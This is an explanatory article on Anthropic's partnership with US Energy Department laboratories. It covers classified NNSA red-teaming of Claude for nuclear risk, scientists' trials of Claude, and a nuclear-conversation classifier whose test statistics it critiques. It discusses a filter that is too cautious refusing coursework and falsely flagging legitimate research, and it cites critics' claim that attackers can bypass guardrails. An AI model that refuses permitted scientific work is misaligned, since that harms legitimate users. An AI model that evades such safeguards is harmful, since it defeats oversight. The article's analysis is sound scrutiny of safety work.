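# Anthropic and the US Department of Energy's national laboratories

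## The Energy Department, its laboratories and the first nuclear tests of Claude

The US Department of Energy (DOE) funds research in energy and the physical sciences and is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons complex. Since early 2024 it has worked with Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Government nuclear specialists began testing in a classified setting that year whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Scientists at the department's 17 national laboratories began using Claude in their research in 2025. In February 2026 the president ordered a stop to the use of Anthropic's products, and that October the company made a $150 million commitment.

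### One department, two kinds of work

The department's odd mix of duties goes back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. After the war, Congress argued over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic power. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Corporate Overview* (2024), Congress chose civilian control in 1946 and created the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the project's laboratories and factories. When Congress abolished the commission in the mid-1970s, a short-lived research agency took over the weapons programme. DOE absorbed that agency in 1977, when Congress wanted one department to deal with the energy crisis. The weapons programme and the physics laboratories had developed together, and they stayed together through each transfer.

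The way the laboratories operate also dates from that period. The government wanted to control the production of fissile material without losing the university scientists and industrial firms that had made the project work, so it owned the sites and paid contractors to run them. DOE still does this almost everywhere. In 2024 it had about 15,700 federal employees and more than 95,000 contractor employees. Sixteen of its laboratories are federally funded but privately operated centres, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* page. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the government runs itself. A scientist who tries Claude at a national laboratory therefore usually works for a university, a non-profit or a company, and only indirectly for the government.

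Three laboratories specialise in nuclear weapons: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, which has its main site in New Mexico. According to the laboratory directors' list (NLDC (2021)), their contractors are Triad National Security, Lawrence Livermore National Security, and National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia. All three answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE that began work in 2000. Congress set it apart partly because of worries about security in the weapons complex, and limited the energy secretary's authority over it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024). NNSA maintains the warhead stockpile, works against the spread of nuclear weapons, prepares for nuclear terrorism and supplies the Navy's reactors. For the 2025 fiscal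 year, the president requested $25 billion for it, including $19.9 billion for weapons.

Most of the other laboratories do open science. As of 2024 a separate under secretary managed thirteen of them, with programmes in fields including particle physics, fusion, biology and advanced computing. But open science and weapons work overlap, especially at the weapons laboratories. The United States has observed a moratorium on explosive nuclear tests since 1992, so the weapons complex has had to find other technical means of judging whether old warheads still work, according to Congressional Research Service analysts. Unclassified science can serve the weapons mission, and vice versa. The Department of Energy credits a single fusion experiment with insights for both clean power and nonproliferation.

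### Why a company cannot judge nuclear risk alone

An AI developer that wants to know whether its model gives dangerous answers needs someone who can recognise them. For nuclear weapons, American law makes such people scarce outside government. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets apart a category of information called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry gives the statutory definition as all information concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. Under *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, information leaves the category only when the government decides that publishing it would pose no undue risk to the country's defence and security.

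Restricted Data is "born secret", which means it is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produced it and from whatever sources, as Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?*. Other information is ordinarily open until an official classifies it. Their main example is a 1979 court case. The writer Howard Morland had used interviews and public material to work out how a hydrogen bomb functions, and the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print the result. The government conceded that the underlying science was public but argued that putting certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous. The judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction against publication.

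A language model also combines material from public sources. Zhang and Henderson think there is a "high chance" that courts would treat a model's working instructions for a bomb as Restricted Data, even if all the information came from the open internet. Their forecast relies heavily on one preliminary ruling that binds no other court. The act's criminal penalties also require an intent to injure the United States, or reason to believe that the information will be used to injure it. Even so, a developer would be rash to ignore the possibility, because the act lets the government seek an injunction before anyone has broken the law.

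An Anthropic employee without a security clearance and access to the real design information cannot check Claude's answer to a question about weapon design, and a fluent wrong answer looks much like a right one. A cleared physicist could tell the difference but might disclose a secret merely by confirming that the answer was correct. If it was correct, the company may now have Restricted Data on its own computers. Anthropic can still test Claude on textbook nuclear physics by itself, but it cannot find out how far the model gets beyond the textbook, which is the part that matters for safety.

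Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, its safety report on the two models, has more than ten pages on biological weapons but only one paragraph on nuclear and radiological risk. The biological pages include methods, thresholds and scores. In one trial, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. In the nuclear and radiological paragraph, Anthropic states that it runs no nuclear evaluations internally and relies on NNSA.

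### The 2024 tests

Anthropic has given both February and April 2024 as the start of this arrangement. It said in February 2025 that in April 2024 it became the first frontier lab, meaning a developer of the most advanced models, to work with NNSA and DOE laboratories on evaluating a model in a Top Secret environment. Top Secret is the highest of the three US classification levels. The system card of May 2025 dates a "formal partnership" with NNSA to February 2024. Most likely, the two sides reached an agreement in February and NNSA staff began testing in April. However, Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that it had partnered with NNSA "last April", which would put the partnership itself in April 2024. The April date is therefore more certain for the tests than for the partnership.

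Anthropic is the source of the claim that the tests were the first. The public learned of them on 14 November 2024, about seven months after they began, when Axios published *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The claim is more cautious in that article, where Anthropic "believes" that no frontier model had been used in a top secret environment before. This caution is sensible because a company cannot know about every classified project.

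NNSA's experts red-teamed Claude, which means they tested it by trying to make it produce harmful output. Red-teamers pose as people with bad intentions, ask for things the model should refuse, and vary their approach when it does refuse. According to Axios, the experts began in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic introduced that June. They wanted to see whether people could misuse the models for purposes such as developing weapons. The pilot was to run through February 2025. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, to prepare Claude for government use.

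Anthropic usually does some red-teaming itself or hires outside experts to do it. Here the government did it directly, because of what Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) calls the "unique sensitivity" of the information. Anthropic contributed by telling NNSA how it had identified and reduced risks in other weapons domains, and NNSA adapted those methods to nuclear questions. The testing seems to have continued after the pilot. The post, from March 2025, describes the evaluation in the present tense, and in August Anthropic wrote that it was continuing to work with NNSA on evaluations.

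Anthropic and the NNSA both gave statements to Axios. Marina Favaro, who led national security policy at Anthropic, said that industry leads in building frontier models while the government has "unique expertise needed to evaluate AI systems for certain national security risks". Wendin Smith, the NNSA official in charge of counterterrorism and counterproliferation, called the agency's expertise "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation" and described testing AI for nuclear and radiological risks as a national security imperative. Neither said what the testers had found.

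The models, the agency, the purpose and the rough dates of the tests are public, but the questions, scores and conclusions are still not, nor are the names of the laboratories that took part or the number of people who did the testing. Anthropic told Axios in 2024 that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. By May 2025 its position was that it does not publish the results. It may not have much to publish. Anthropic says that, to protect sensitive information, NNSA gives it only "high-level metrics and guidance" rather than the full results.

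Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must judge before releasing a frontier model whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But for the nuclear part, it has to rely on a summary from NNSA. Outsiders have even less information. In March 2025 Anthropic said that current models fell short of posing substantially elevated national security risks, but the evidence it published concerned cybersecurity and biology. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, and the reasons it gave again concerned biology. The absence of nuclear findings from these statements is only weak evidence that the nuclear tests turned up nothing alarming, because an alarming result would probably have been secret too.

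A year of red-teaming led NNSA and Anthropic to begin developing protective measures together, including a classifier that sorts nuclear-related conversations into concerning and benign. In its February 2025 statement, Anthropic described the evaluation as a study of how language models might contribute to nuclear security risks "or help to address" them. By the company's account, the government was examining Claude from the start as a possible tool as well as a possible threat.

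### The October 2024 memorandum

On 24 October 2024, three weeks before the tests became public, the White House made this kind of testing official policy. President Joe Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divided the testing of frontier models among federal agencies. The AI Safety Institute, a new body within the Commerce Department, would lead voluntary unclassified testing for most dangers, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI had already signed testing agreements with the institute that August. The memorandum excluded nuclear risk from the institute's remit and assigned it to DOE.

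Under its instructions, DOE had 120 days, acting mainly through NNSA, to seek to develop a capability for "rapid systematic testing" of nuclear and radiological risks. This meant facilities that could run tests using Restricted Data and classified intelligence about threats, a set of automated evaluations, and an interface for human red-teamers. It also meant technical and legal arrangements for moving companies' models into those facilities quickly and securely, since the test questions could be too secret to take out.

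Within 180 days, DOE was to complete its first evaluations under the new system, each within 30 days of NNSA receiving the model at the right classification level. It was to test models as they came and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training on selected material. Fine-tuning makes the test harder, since a determined adversary might modify a model too. Within 270 days, and every year after that, DOE was to send the president an assessment with a summary of each evaluation, a recommendation on whether corrective action was needed, and a judgement on whether the testing methods were good enough.

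Under Biden's memorandum, the classified tests were to be voluntary for companies, like the unclassified ones, and the yearly assessment was for the president rather than the public. The work with Claude was already six months old, and the memorandum was meant to turn NNSA's arrangement with one company into a standing service for any frontier model. Counting from 24 October 2024, the three deadlines fell in February, April and July 2025, all after Donald Trump's inauguration. Axios noted in November 2024 that it was unclear whether such partnerships would survive the change of president.

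Biden's instructions to DOE also went beyond testing. *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), a press release issued the following day, lists tasks that include leading the nuclear safety tests and building large facilities that could use frontier AI for scientific research. Jill Hruby, who then headed NNSA, called the department "unique among federal agencies" in how it merges science and national security. The department checking Claude for nuclear dangers was therefore also a likely customer for it. In February 2025, the month the nuclear pilot was due to end, DOE invited its scientists to try commercial models at the AI Jam. Anthropic presented the event as an expansion of the same partnership "beyond security testing".

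## Scientists try Claude: the AI Jam and the Livermore deployment

On 28 February 2025, scientists at nine national laboratories spent a day trying commercial AI models on problems from their own research. Argonne National Laboratory's announcement, *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session*, lists the hosts as Berkeley and Livermore in California, Pacific Northwest, Idaho, Los Alamos, Argonne, Oak Ridge, Princeton Plasma Physics and Brookhaven. Scientists from other DOE laboratories could join as guests. Anthropic provided Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had released that week, and OpenAI provided reasoning models, chiefly o3-mini. A reasoning model works through a problem in steps before it answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could either do this or reply at once.

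The AI Jam's organisers wanted data on how the models handled realistic research tasks. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *National labs, industry host ‘jam session’ to test AI models*, they also hoped to lay the groundwork for benchmark problems, standard tests for comparing models.

### How the day worked

Participants applied in advance and brought their own problems. Berkeley Lab's event page scheduled fifteen minutes for instructions from OpenAI, five and a half hours for work with the models and an hour for writing up the analysis. The rules of engagement in Argonne National Laboratory's *1000-Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025) suggested working alone or in teams of two or three, so that nobody got stuck and teammates could observe the model together. Everyone had to save their prompts, the model's outputs and their own notes as readable text. They could use other AI tools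 for comparison if they added the full record of those runs.

The organisers planned to pool these records and check them in stages. Participants could first remove anything they had entered by mistake, such as sensitive information. Laboratory leaders would then look for single entries that were sensitive and for entries that became sensitive when combined, which had been the worry in the *Progressive* case. Finally, each company would review the sessions that used its models and flag items for removal.

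Under the same rules, the laboratories and the companies could use the approved records for research, evaluation, and training models. This is valuable to a developer because working physicists and chemists rarely spend a day writing hard questions and commenting on the answers. But nobody could share the records with outsiders, and the laboratories and companies had to review publications based on them. Publications also could not link results to a particular model unless all the participating companies agreed. Outsiders were therefore unlikely from the start to learn how well Claude had done.

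### How many came, and how many used Claude

Attendance figures for the AI Jam vary widely. The Hill's *Energy Department scientists participate in ‘AI Jam’ with OpenAI, Anthropic* reported nearly 1,000 scientists, and OpenAI's *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025), published on the day of the event, reported over 1,000. Later counts are higher. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) gave over 1,400, Berkeley Lab gave 1,500, and Brookhaven's account, *It's Time to Jam* by Plata and Yazak, gave more than 1,600.

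The higher figures are more believable. Livermore had over 300 participants, Berkeley about 200 and Brookhaven more than 120. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* (2025) gives nearly 250 for Los Alamos, including almost 50 guests from Sandia. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Researchers Put Frontier AI Models Through Paces to See What Sticks* (2025) gives more than 100 for Pacific Northwest. These five sites had about 970 participants in total, not counting Argonne, Oak Ridge, Idaho or Princeton.

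OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”* gives totals of more than 4,000 research questions and 20,000 prompts from 1,500 scientists, or about thirteen prompts per scientist and five per question. OpenAI presents the day as a joint event with the laboratories and doesn't mention Anthropic, so the totals probably leave out what people asked Claude. Anthropic does not appear to have published its own count.

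It is also unclear how many of the laboratories used Claude. Los Alamos gives the most specific account, reporting that participants there, including the Sandia guests, had both Claude 3.7 and o3-mini. Berkeley, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest also say their scientists tested both companies' models. At Berkeley, though, Claude seems to have been an optional extra. The event page offered everyone access to reasoning models from companies "such as OpenAI" and directed those interested in Claude to separate documents. OpenAI offered two training sessions beforehand, and Anthropic offered one, three days before the event.

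Brookhaven's scientists worked with OpenAI's models. Plata and Yazak mention Claude 3.7 Sonnet only as a model Anthropic offered to "several labs". Livermore's newsletter doesn't name a model, although Anthropic later listed the Jam among the events leading up to the laboratory's adoption of Claude. Argonne promised both companies' models but didn't say who would use which, and it is even less clear who used which models at Idaho and Princeton. Scientists at four or more of the nine sites could therefore use Claude, but the number who did is unknown.

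### What the models got right and wrong

Russell Bent, an applied mathematician at Los Alamos, wanted code to model how natural gas moves through pipelines. This was a good test because he had built other versions himself and could compare them. He first asked the model to summarise the mathematical formulations in the academic literature, and it correctly identified many of them. It then wrote code that he said could go directly into the existing codebase. Los Alamos doesn't state whether Bent was using Claude or OpenAI's o3-mini. His colleague Kipton Barros, who works on theoretical physics, found such models useful for learning about unfamiliar fields but said that the reliability of their output "remains a concern".

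Paul Baity had a harder day at Brookhaven with OpenAI's models. He was trying to add quasiparticles, which are disturbances in a material that behave like particles, to an open-source program that simulates how vibrations and electric charges travel through silicon. The model quickly wrote the files that define the new particle, but it got the particle's spin wrong and could not identify which other files needed the definition. Baity pointed it to the right ones, then spent most of the rest of the day fixing errors before he had working code. He concluded that the model was useful for bare-bones code and minor errors, but that for moderately complex code, prompting it probably takes as much time as it saves.

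Brookhaven also produced the clearest scientific result of the Jam, again with an OpenAI model. The physicist Weiguo Yin works on the Ising model, a simplified picture of a magnet in which each spin points either up or down. In *Site-decorated model for unconventional frustrated magnets*, Yin (2025) attaches an extra spin to every site of a chain. In a magnetic field, the chain's original spins can then all flip within an extremely narrow range of temperatures. During the Jam, o3-mini-high checked the derivation and found a neater equation for the temperature at which the flip happens. That temperature depends on the field, the magnetic moments of the two kinds of spin and the coupling between them, but not on how strongly the spins along the chain interact. Yin's paper appeared in a journal in March 2026.

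Yin then gave the same AI model a harder problem, described in *Exact Solution of the Frustrated Potts Model with Next-Nearest-Neighbor Interactions* (2025). The Potts model lets each spin take any number of states, *q*, while the Ising model allows two. Solving it requires finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix with *q*² rows and columns, which is nine by nine when *q* is three. Through a series of prompts, and despite "quite a few errors" in the AI's answers, Yin and the AI found a symmetry that reduced this matrix to two by two. The AI could not go further, but Yin noticed that the solutions for two and three states both ended in a two-by-two matrix and used this to work out the solution for any number of states.

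These cases show that early-2025 models could help an expert able to catch their mistakes. They are weak evidence of how often that happened, because press offices chose most of the stories and Yin's is a rare success. Even the full records would not allow a fair comparison of Claude and o3-mini, because the participants were volunteers with their own problems, and nobody assigned the models at random or tested them on a common set of questions.

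An earlier, smaller jam at Argonne gives some idea of what a proper analysis would involve. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the event, held on 1 November 2024, captured 180 conversations with OpenAI's o1-preview. Afterwards, 59% of the researchers said that such models noticeably or significantly improved productivity, and half rated the solutions strong or exceptional, but only 21% found them notably novel or groundbreaking. These ratings could not show which scientific skills were weak, so the team had another AI model grade 125 of the conversations. The weaknesses it found included experimental design and the critical evaluation of evidence. Cappello and colleagues warn that people still need to validate these grades, because AI judges make things up and tend to be too generous.

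The same paper contains a rare published test of Claude at a DOE laboratory. In August 2024, Argonne researchers asked several models to help them arrive at a recently published method for saving an AI model's state during training without slowing the training. Claude 3 got an F on the literature search for making things up, and it later proposed a solution that did not work. Perplexity Pro, which can look up sources, found the paper describing the method and got an A. The test covered only one problem and used the generation of Claude that NNSA had begun red-teaming that April, so it is weak evidence about Claude 3.7 Sonnet or later models.

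OpenAI and Pacific Northwest both said that a follow-up report would present the findings of the 2025 Jam. Neither that report nor any benchmark built from the records appears to be public. The public has only the laboratories' news stories, the companies' statements and a few papers by participants. Oak Ridge held a much smaller event on 1 May 2025, where 14 teams used ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models on problems in nuclear energy, such as controlling fusion reactors (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2025). That event did lead to a publication, *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (2025).

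### Claude for all of Livermore

Livermore, which had the largest known turnout at the Jam, later offered Claude to its entire staff of about 10,000. It first ran a pilot of Claude for Enterprise, the version for whole organisations. Anthropic calls the pilot successful but does not give its size or explain what counted as success. In March 2025, about 3,200 Livermore scientists and operational staff saw Claude first-hand at an event called aiEDGE for Innovation Day. In July, Anthropic announced the expansion to all staff, describing it as one of the largest deployments of Claude for Enterprise in the DOE laboratories.

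These figures all measure access or attendance. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how many of the 10,000 people used Claude, how often they used it, or whether their research went faster. Greg Herweg, Livermore's chief technology officer, said in the announcement that the partnership "demonstrates how frontier AI can amplify the capabilities of world-class researchers". The announcement includes no results to support this claim, though it may be true.

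Anthropic listed many uses for Claude at Livermore. The laboratory runs the National Atmospheric Release Advisory Center, and Anthropic wrote that Claude supports teams analysing the centre's data to respond to nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological incidents. Other teams on the list work on fusion energy, 3D printing, biosecurity simulations and code for supercomputers. Some of the claims are in the present tense and others concern "potential", but none describes finished work. Climate science seems to have been dropped from the list. Washington Technology's *Anthropic’s Claude for Enterprise expands deployment at Lawrence Livermore* (2025) and FedScoop's *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab* both included it among the planned uses, but the version that Anthropic updated on 11 July with information from Livermore does not mention it.

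Nuclear deterrence is the most striking item, and probably the easiest to misread, because the service was not yet approved even for the most sensitive unclassified data. Livermore is one of the three weapons laboratories, and Anthropic suggested that its scientists could use Claude to analyse nuclear simulations. It also wrote of sharing insights among teams "potentially spanning classified and unclassified projects". FedScoop reported that Livermore would eventually get a version that met FedRAMP High, the level of approval needed for the most sensitive unclassified data and the strictest in the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use.

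FedRAMP approval does not cover classified information, even at the High level, so it would not have allowed anyone to enter Restricted Data about weapon design. NNSA's testers had worked with Claude in a Top Secret environment the year before, but Anthropic's announcement mentions no such arrangement for Livermore's scientists. In July 2025, then, Claude most likely contributed to nuclear deterrence through peripheral tasks such as searching the open literature, writing general-purpose code and drafting documents.

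Anthropic also listed security features such as single sign-on, audit logs and role-based access controls. These help a laboratory control who uses Claude and record what they do, but scientists still have to know what they may paste into it. The Department of Energy's policy on generative AI leaves its contractors, including Livermore's operator, under existing rules such as federal information-security law and DOE orders.

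Sandia had already developed its own system, SandiaAI Chat, in May 2024, according to AFCEA's *Sandia National Laboratories Develops Generative AI Platform*. Sandia does not share the questions and answers with companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI, so its employees can use the system for sensitive unclassified work.

Livermore's officials usually discuss the limits of AI in general rather than Claude's in particular. Brian Spears, director of the laboratory's AI Innovation Incubator, said of the Jam that staff needed to learn what the models can do and "what they can't yet do". Kim Budil, the laboratory's director, writes in its *AI at LLNL* that Livermore wants the benefits of AI while ensuring that people deploy the tools "responsibly, securely and for meaningful mission impact".

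Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LLNL students, mentors put agentic AI tools to work at cross-laboratory clinic* (2026) describes a training clinic held in July 2026. The organisers explained that a coding agent can inspect files, run programs and use outside tools, while a chatbot mainly converses. An agent can therefore automate more of a scientist's work, but it also needs careful review, secure data handling and clear validation of results. In the main exercise, participants built AI tools to find bent, broken or missing struts in X-ray scans of 3D-printed lattices, and could check the results against known answers. An Anthropic representative sat on the clinic's industry panel, five months after the president ordered a stop to the use of the company's products.

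## The 2025 nuclear classifier and its bearing on scientific use

In August 2025, a month after announcing Claude for all of Livermore's staff, Anthropic announced a classifier it had developed with NNSA to guard against people using Claude to develop nuclear weapons. The classifier separates concerning conversations from benign ones, which Anthropic compares to a spam filter sorting email.

The sorting is hard because a student with reactor-physics homework, a hospital physicist and a Livermore scientist may all use the same model, and reactors and bombs depend on much of the same physics. Claude may help someone build a weapon if it is too permissive, but it refuses coursework if it is too cautious. The classifier labels the conversation, not the person, so Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) was a little generous in presenting it as a way to tell a scientist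 asking about reactors from a spy after weapons secrets. A cleared weapons physicist and a spy who typed the same words would presumably get the same label. Students rarely need to ask what a spy would ask, but people at the three weapons laboratories sometimes need to.

### How Anthropic and NNSA built it

NNSA used its findings from red-teaming Claude to list indicators meant to distinguish conversations about weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it. This avoided much of the difficulty with Restricted Data, because the company could build a filter without learning the secrets behind the indicators.

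Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier. To test it, they needed conversations whose correct labels they already knew. Anthropic did not want to expose its users' chats, and NNSA had to keep some of its information classified, so the company generated synthetic prompts from examples NNSA provided. It made more than 300, some concerning and some benign, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose experts checked the labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

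This is a sensible way to build a classifier, but it makes the test score less reliable, because a developer who keeps adjusting a system until it handles a set of examples will get an inflated score on those examples. Anthropic does not say whether it held back fresh prompts for the final test, though it calls the testing preliminary. The score also measures agreement with NNSA's view of which conversations are concerning, so it cannot reveal a danger that NNSA left off its list.

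### What the test scores can support

The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning conversations and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. It missed 5.2% of the concerning conversations, or about one in nineteen. (Axios at first reported this error the wrong way round, as benign conversations labelled harmful, and later corrected its story.)

The test set's approximate split can be calculated from these percentages. If *p* is the share of concerning conversations, then 0.948*p* + (1 − *p*) = 0.962, which makes *p* about 0.73. In a set of 300, that is about 220 concerning conversations and 80 benign ones. The exact numbers could differ by several either way because the published figures are rounded and the set was somewhat larger than 300.

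Eighty benign conversations are a small sample for a claim of no false positives. If the classifier wrongly flags a fraction *f* of all benign conversations, the chance that it flags none of *n* independent ones is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest *f* that is still reasonably plausible after a test with no flags, which is about 3/*n* when *f* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no flags in 80 conversations, the true rate could still be about 3.75%, or one in 27.

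Whether that matters depends on the ratio of benign to concerning conversations. Anthropic says nuclear conversations are rare but has not published a count, so the table below uses invented figures of a million benign nuclear conversations and 100 concerning ones, of which the classifier would catch about 95.

| True false-positive rate | Benign conversations flagged | Share of all flags that are correct | Benign test conversations needed, with none flagged |
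|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75% | 37,500 | 0.25% | 80 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% | 30,000 |

The true rate may well be far below 3.75%, but a test with 80 benign conversations is too small to show which of the three rows is right. In the first row, reviewers would look at about 400 flagged conversations to find one that was flagged correctly. The test is also too small to support Anthropic's statement that its result suggests the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning".

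The catch rate has a margin of error too, since about a dozen misses among some 220 conversations are consistent with a true miss rate of roughly 3% to 9%. All of these ranges assume that real conversations resemble the synthetic ones. Anthropic concedes that its test data contained clear examples of each kind, while real traffic was "more complex and surprising". A person with bad intentions would also try to make a conversation look harmless.

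### What happened in use

Anthropic deployed the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier soon produced false positives by flagging some conversations that were only about the news. A later step, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, reviews several flagged conversations together, and it correctly identified these as harmless.

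This second check makes the numbers in the table less alarming. A rough filter can be useful if a more careful check follows it, and most of the 37,500 false alarms might never reach a human reviewer. But the second check covers only conversations the classifier flagged, so it can't recover the concerning ones the classifier missed.

Anthropic also reported that the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts sent to Claude by some of its own red-teamers, who did not know the classifier was running. This is better evidence than a test they expected, but the red-teamers worked for Anthropic, and the company did not say how many prompts they sent or how many the classifier caught. It also published no error rates from real use. Anthropic could estimate the false-alarm rate by reviewing flagged conversations, but the miss rate is much harder to estimate because someone would have to search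 the unflagged ones.

How a false positive affects a scientist depends on what Anthropic does with the flag. The company's August 2025 account describes monitoring and review, and does not say that a flag makes Claude refuse to answer. If flags don't block answers, a reactor physicist whose conversation is wrongly flagged loses some privacy but can keep working. Blocking would be more disruptive. Anthropic uses real-time "classifier guards" for chemical and biological weapons, and its *Risk Report* (2026) describes manual vetting of users who are exempt from them. National laboratories would be obvious candidates for a similar exemption if the nuclear classifier began to block answers.

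The government already has Claude Gov, a version of Claude that Anthropic trained for national security work. It refuses fewer requests that might be relevant to that work. Its users need at least a Secret clearance and must work from accredited networks. As of February 2026, Anthropic did not monitor how they used it, so the nuclear classifier presumably was not screening their conversations. The safeguard for these users is therefore mainly control over who gets access. That suits weapons scientists, whose ordinary questions a filter might flag, but it leaves the government to catch any misuse by cleared insiders.

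### A lower place in Anthropic's published policy

Anthropic does not appear to have published new scores for the nuclear classifier since August 2025. Meanwhile, nuclear weapons have become less prominent in its main safety policy. The October 2024 version covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, according to AGORA's summary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect in July 2026, has weapon-specific thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. It lists weapons development in general as an example under a separate threshold for AI that can automate the work of top research teams.

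The change seems to date from the policy's third edition in February 2026, since that month's *Risk Report* covers the categories listed in the policy and has no nuclear section. Anthropic's general criteria for choosing its priorities include high expected damage, a clear role for AI beyond that of other technologies, and a check against history. Nuclear weapons easily meet the damage criterion but may not meet the one on AI's role, though this is a guess because the company does not explain the omission there.

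The change does not show that Anthropic stopped caring about the subject, because the policy covers only the risks that the company puts first, and other rules and teams deal with the rest. In July 2026 Anthropic was hiring analysts to work on nuclear, chemical and biological harm, according to *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026). But the change does affect what outsiders can learn. Anthropic aims to have independent reviewers examine its risk reports, and they are likely to give less scrutiny to a subject that has no section in those reports.

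There is also no public evidence of attempted nuclear misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists the seven areas they fall into, which include biological misuse and conventional weapons but not nuclear weapons. Perhaps nobody made a serious attempt, or the classifier missed one, or Anthropic told only the government.

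### Is there a risk to guard against?

Some critics think the classifier addresses a danger nobody has shown to exist. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, made this case in Matthew Gault's WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (2025). She argued that if Claude never learned from sensitive nuclear material, then a failure to extract nuclear secrets shows only that it had none, and reveals little about how thorough NNSA's questions were. She saw no evidence that such a model would develop nuclear capabilities without further training. Anthropic replied that much of its safety work, including the classifier, is meant to prepare for future risks.

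Khlaaf is right that when a model passes a safety test because it lacks the relevant knowledge, the result is poor evidence about the next model. Her point about training data is weaker, because dangerous knowledge can also come from public sources. Zhang and Henderson recount that in 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information, and the government classified his work. A paper design is far from a weapon, but the case suggests that skill in combining open sources matters, and AI models have been getting better at this.

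The sceptics have partial support from within the industry. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation held workshops with nuclear security experts. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) reports that the experts considered a malicious actor's main obstacle to be obtaining high-quality nuclear material, rather than hazardous knowledge. They were most concerned about theft of such material and sabotage of nuclear facilities, and suggested that it may make more sense to focus on strengthening security at those sites than on the AI models.

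The workshops deliberately excluded weapons development, partly because it is hard to assess without classified information. Their conclusion is therefore more convincing for a terrorist group with no material than for a state that already has some. It also suggests that the classifier may have a gap, because NNSA's indicators concern weapons development and someone planning theft or sabotage might never mention weapons. Whether the indicators cover such cases is not public.

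Another objection from Khlaaf's institute bears more directly on the national laboratories. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), which she wrote with Sofia Guerra, is mainly about using generative AI to license nuclear plants. It warns that such projects, and weapons-related partnerships like OpenAI's with the laboratories, could give sensitive nuclear information to companies that lack the expertise to classify it or manage its misuse. A model trained on that information might later reveal it. Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that attackers can bypass any guardrail, citing research from 2022 and 2023. Anthropic does not promise otherwise, and says it cannot guarantee that even its stronger chemical and biological safeguards will work against attackers who keep adapting.

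Together, the two halves of Khlaaf's argument imply that a model that is safe because it has never seen nuclear secrets could become less safe through scientific use, if the laboratories' data entered its training. Nothing public suggests that this has happened with Claude. On this view, though, the planned reviews of the AI Jam records for sensitive entries matter more than the classifier, because they would keep the knowledge out of training.

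Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists took the risk more seriously than Khlaaf did, but he too told WIRED that government secrecy makes it difficult to judge what the classifier has achieved. Outsiders have to trust judgements they cannot see about which questions are dangerous and how well Claude answers them. The industry's own work will not help them much. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the forum releases such material only after expert review, because publication could help or inspire an attacker.

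Some of the evidence could probably still be public. A false-positive rate from a few thousand ordinary reactor-physics conversations would contain no weapons secrets, and it is the figure scientists care about most. Publishing the conversations themselves would be riskier, because people could use them to work out what the classifier flags.

### The laboratories as testers, designers and users

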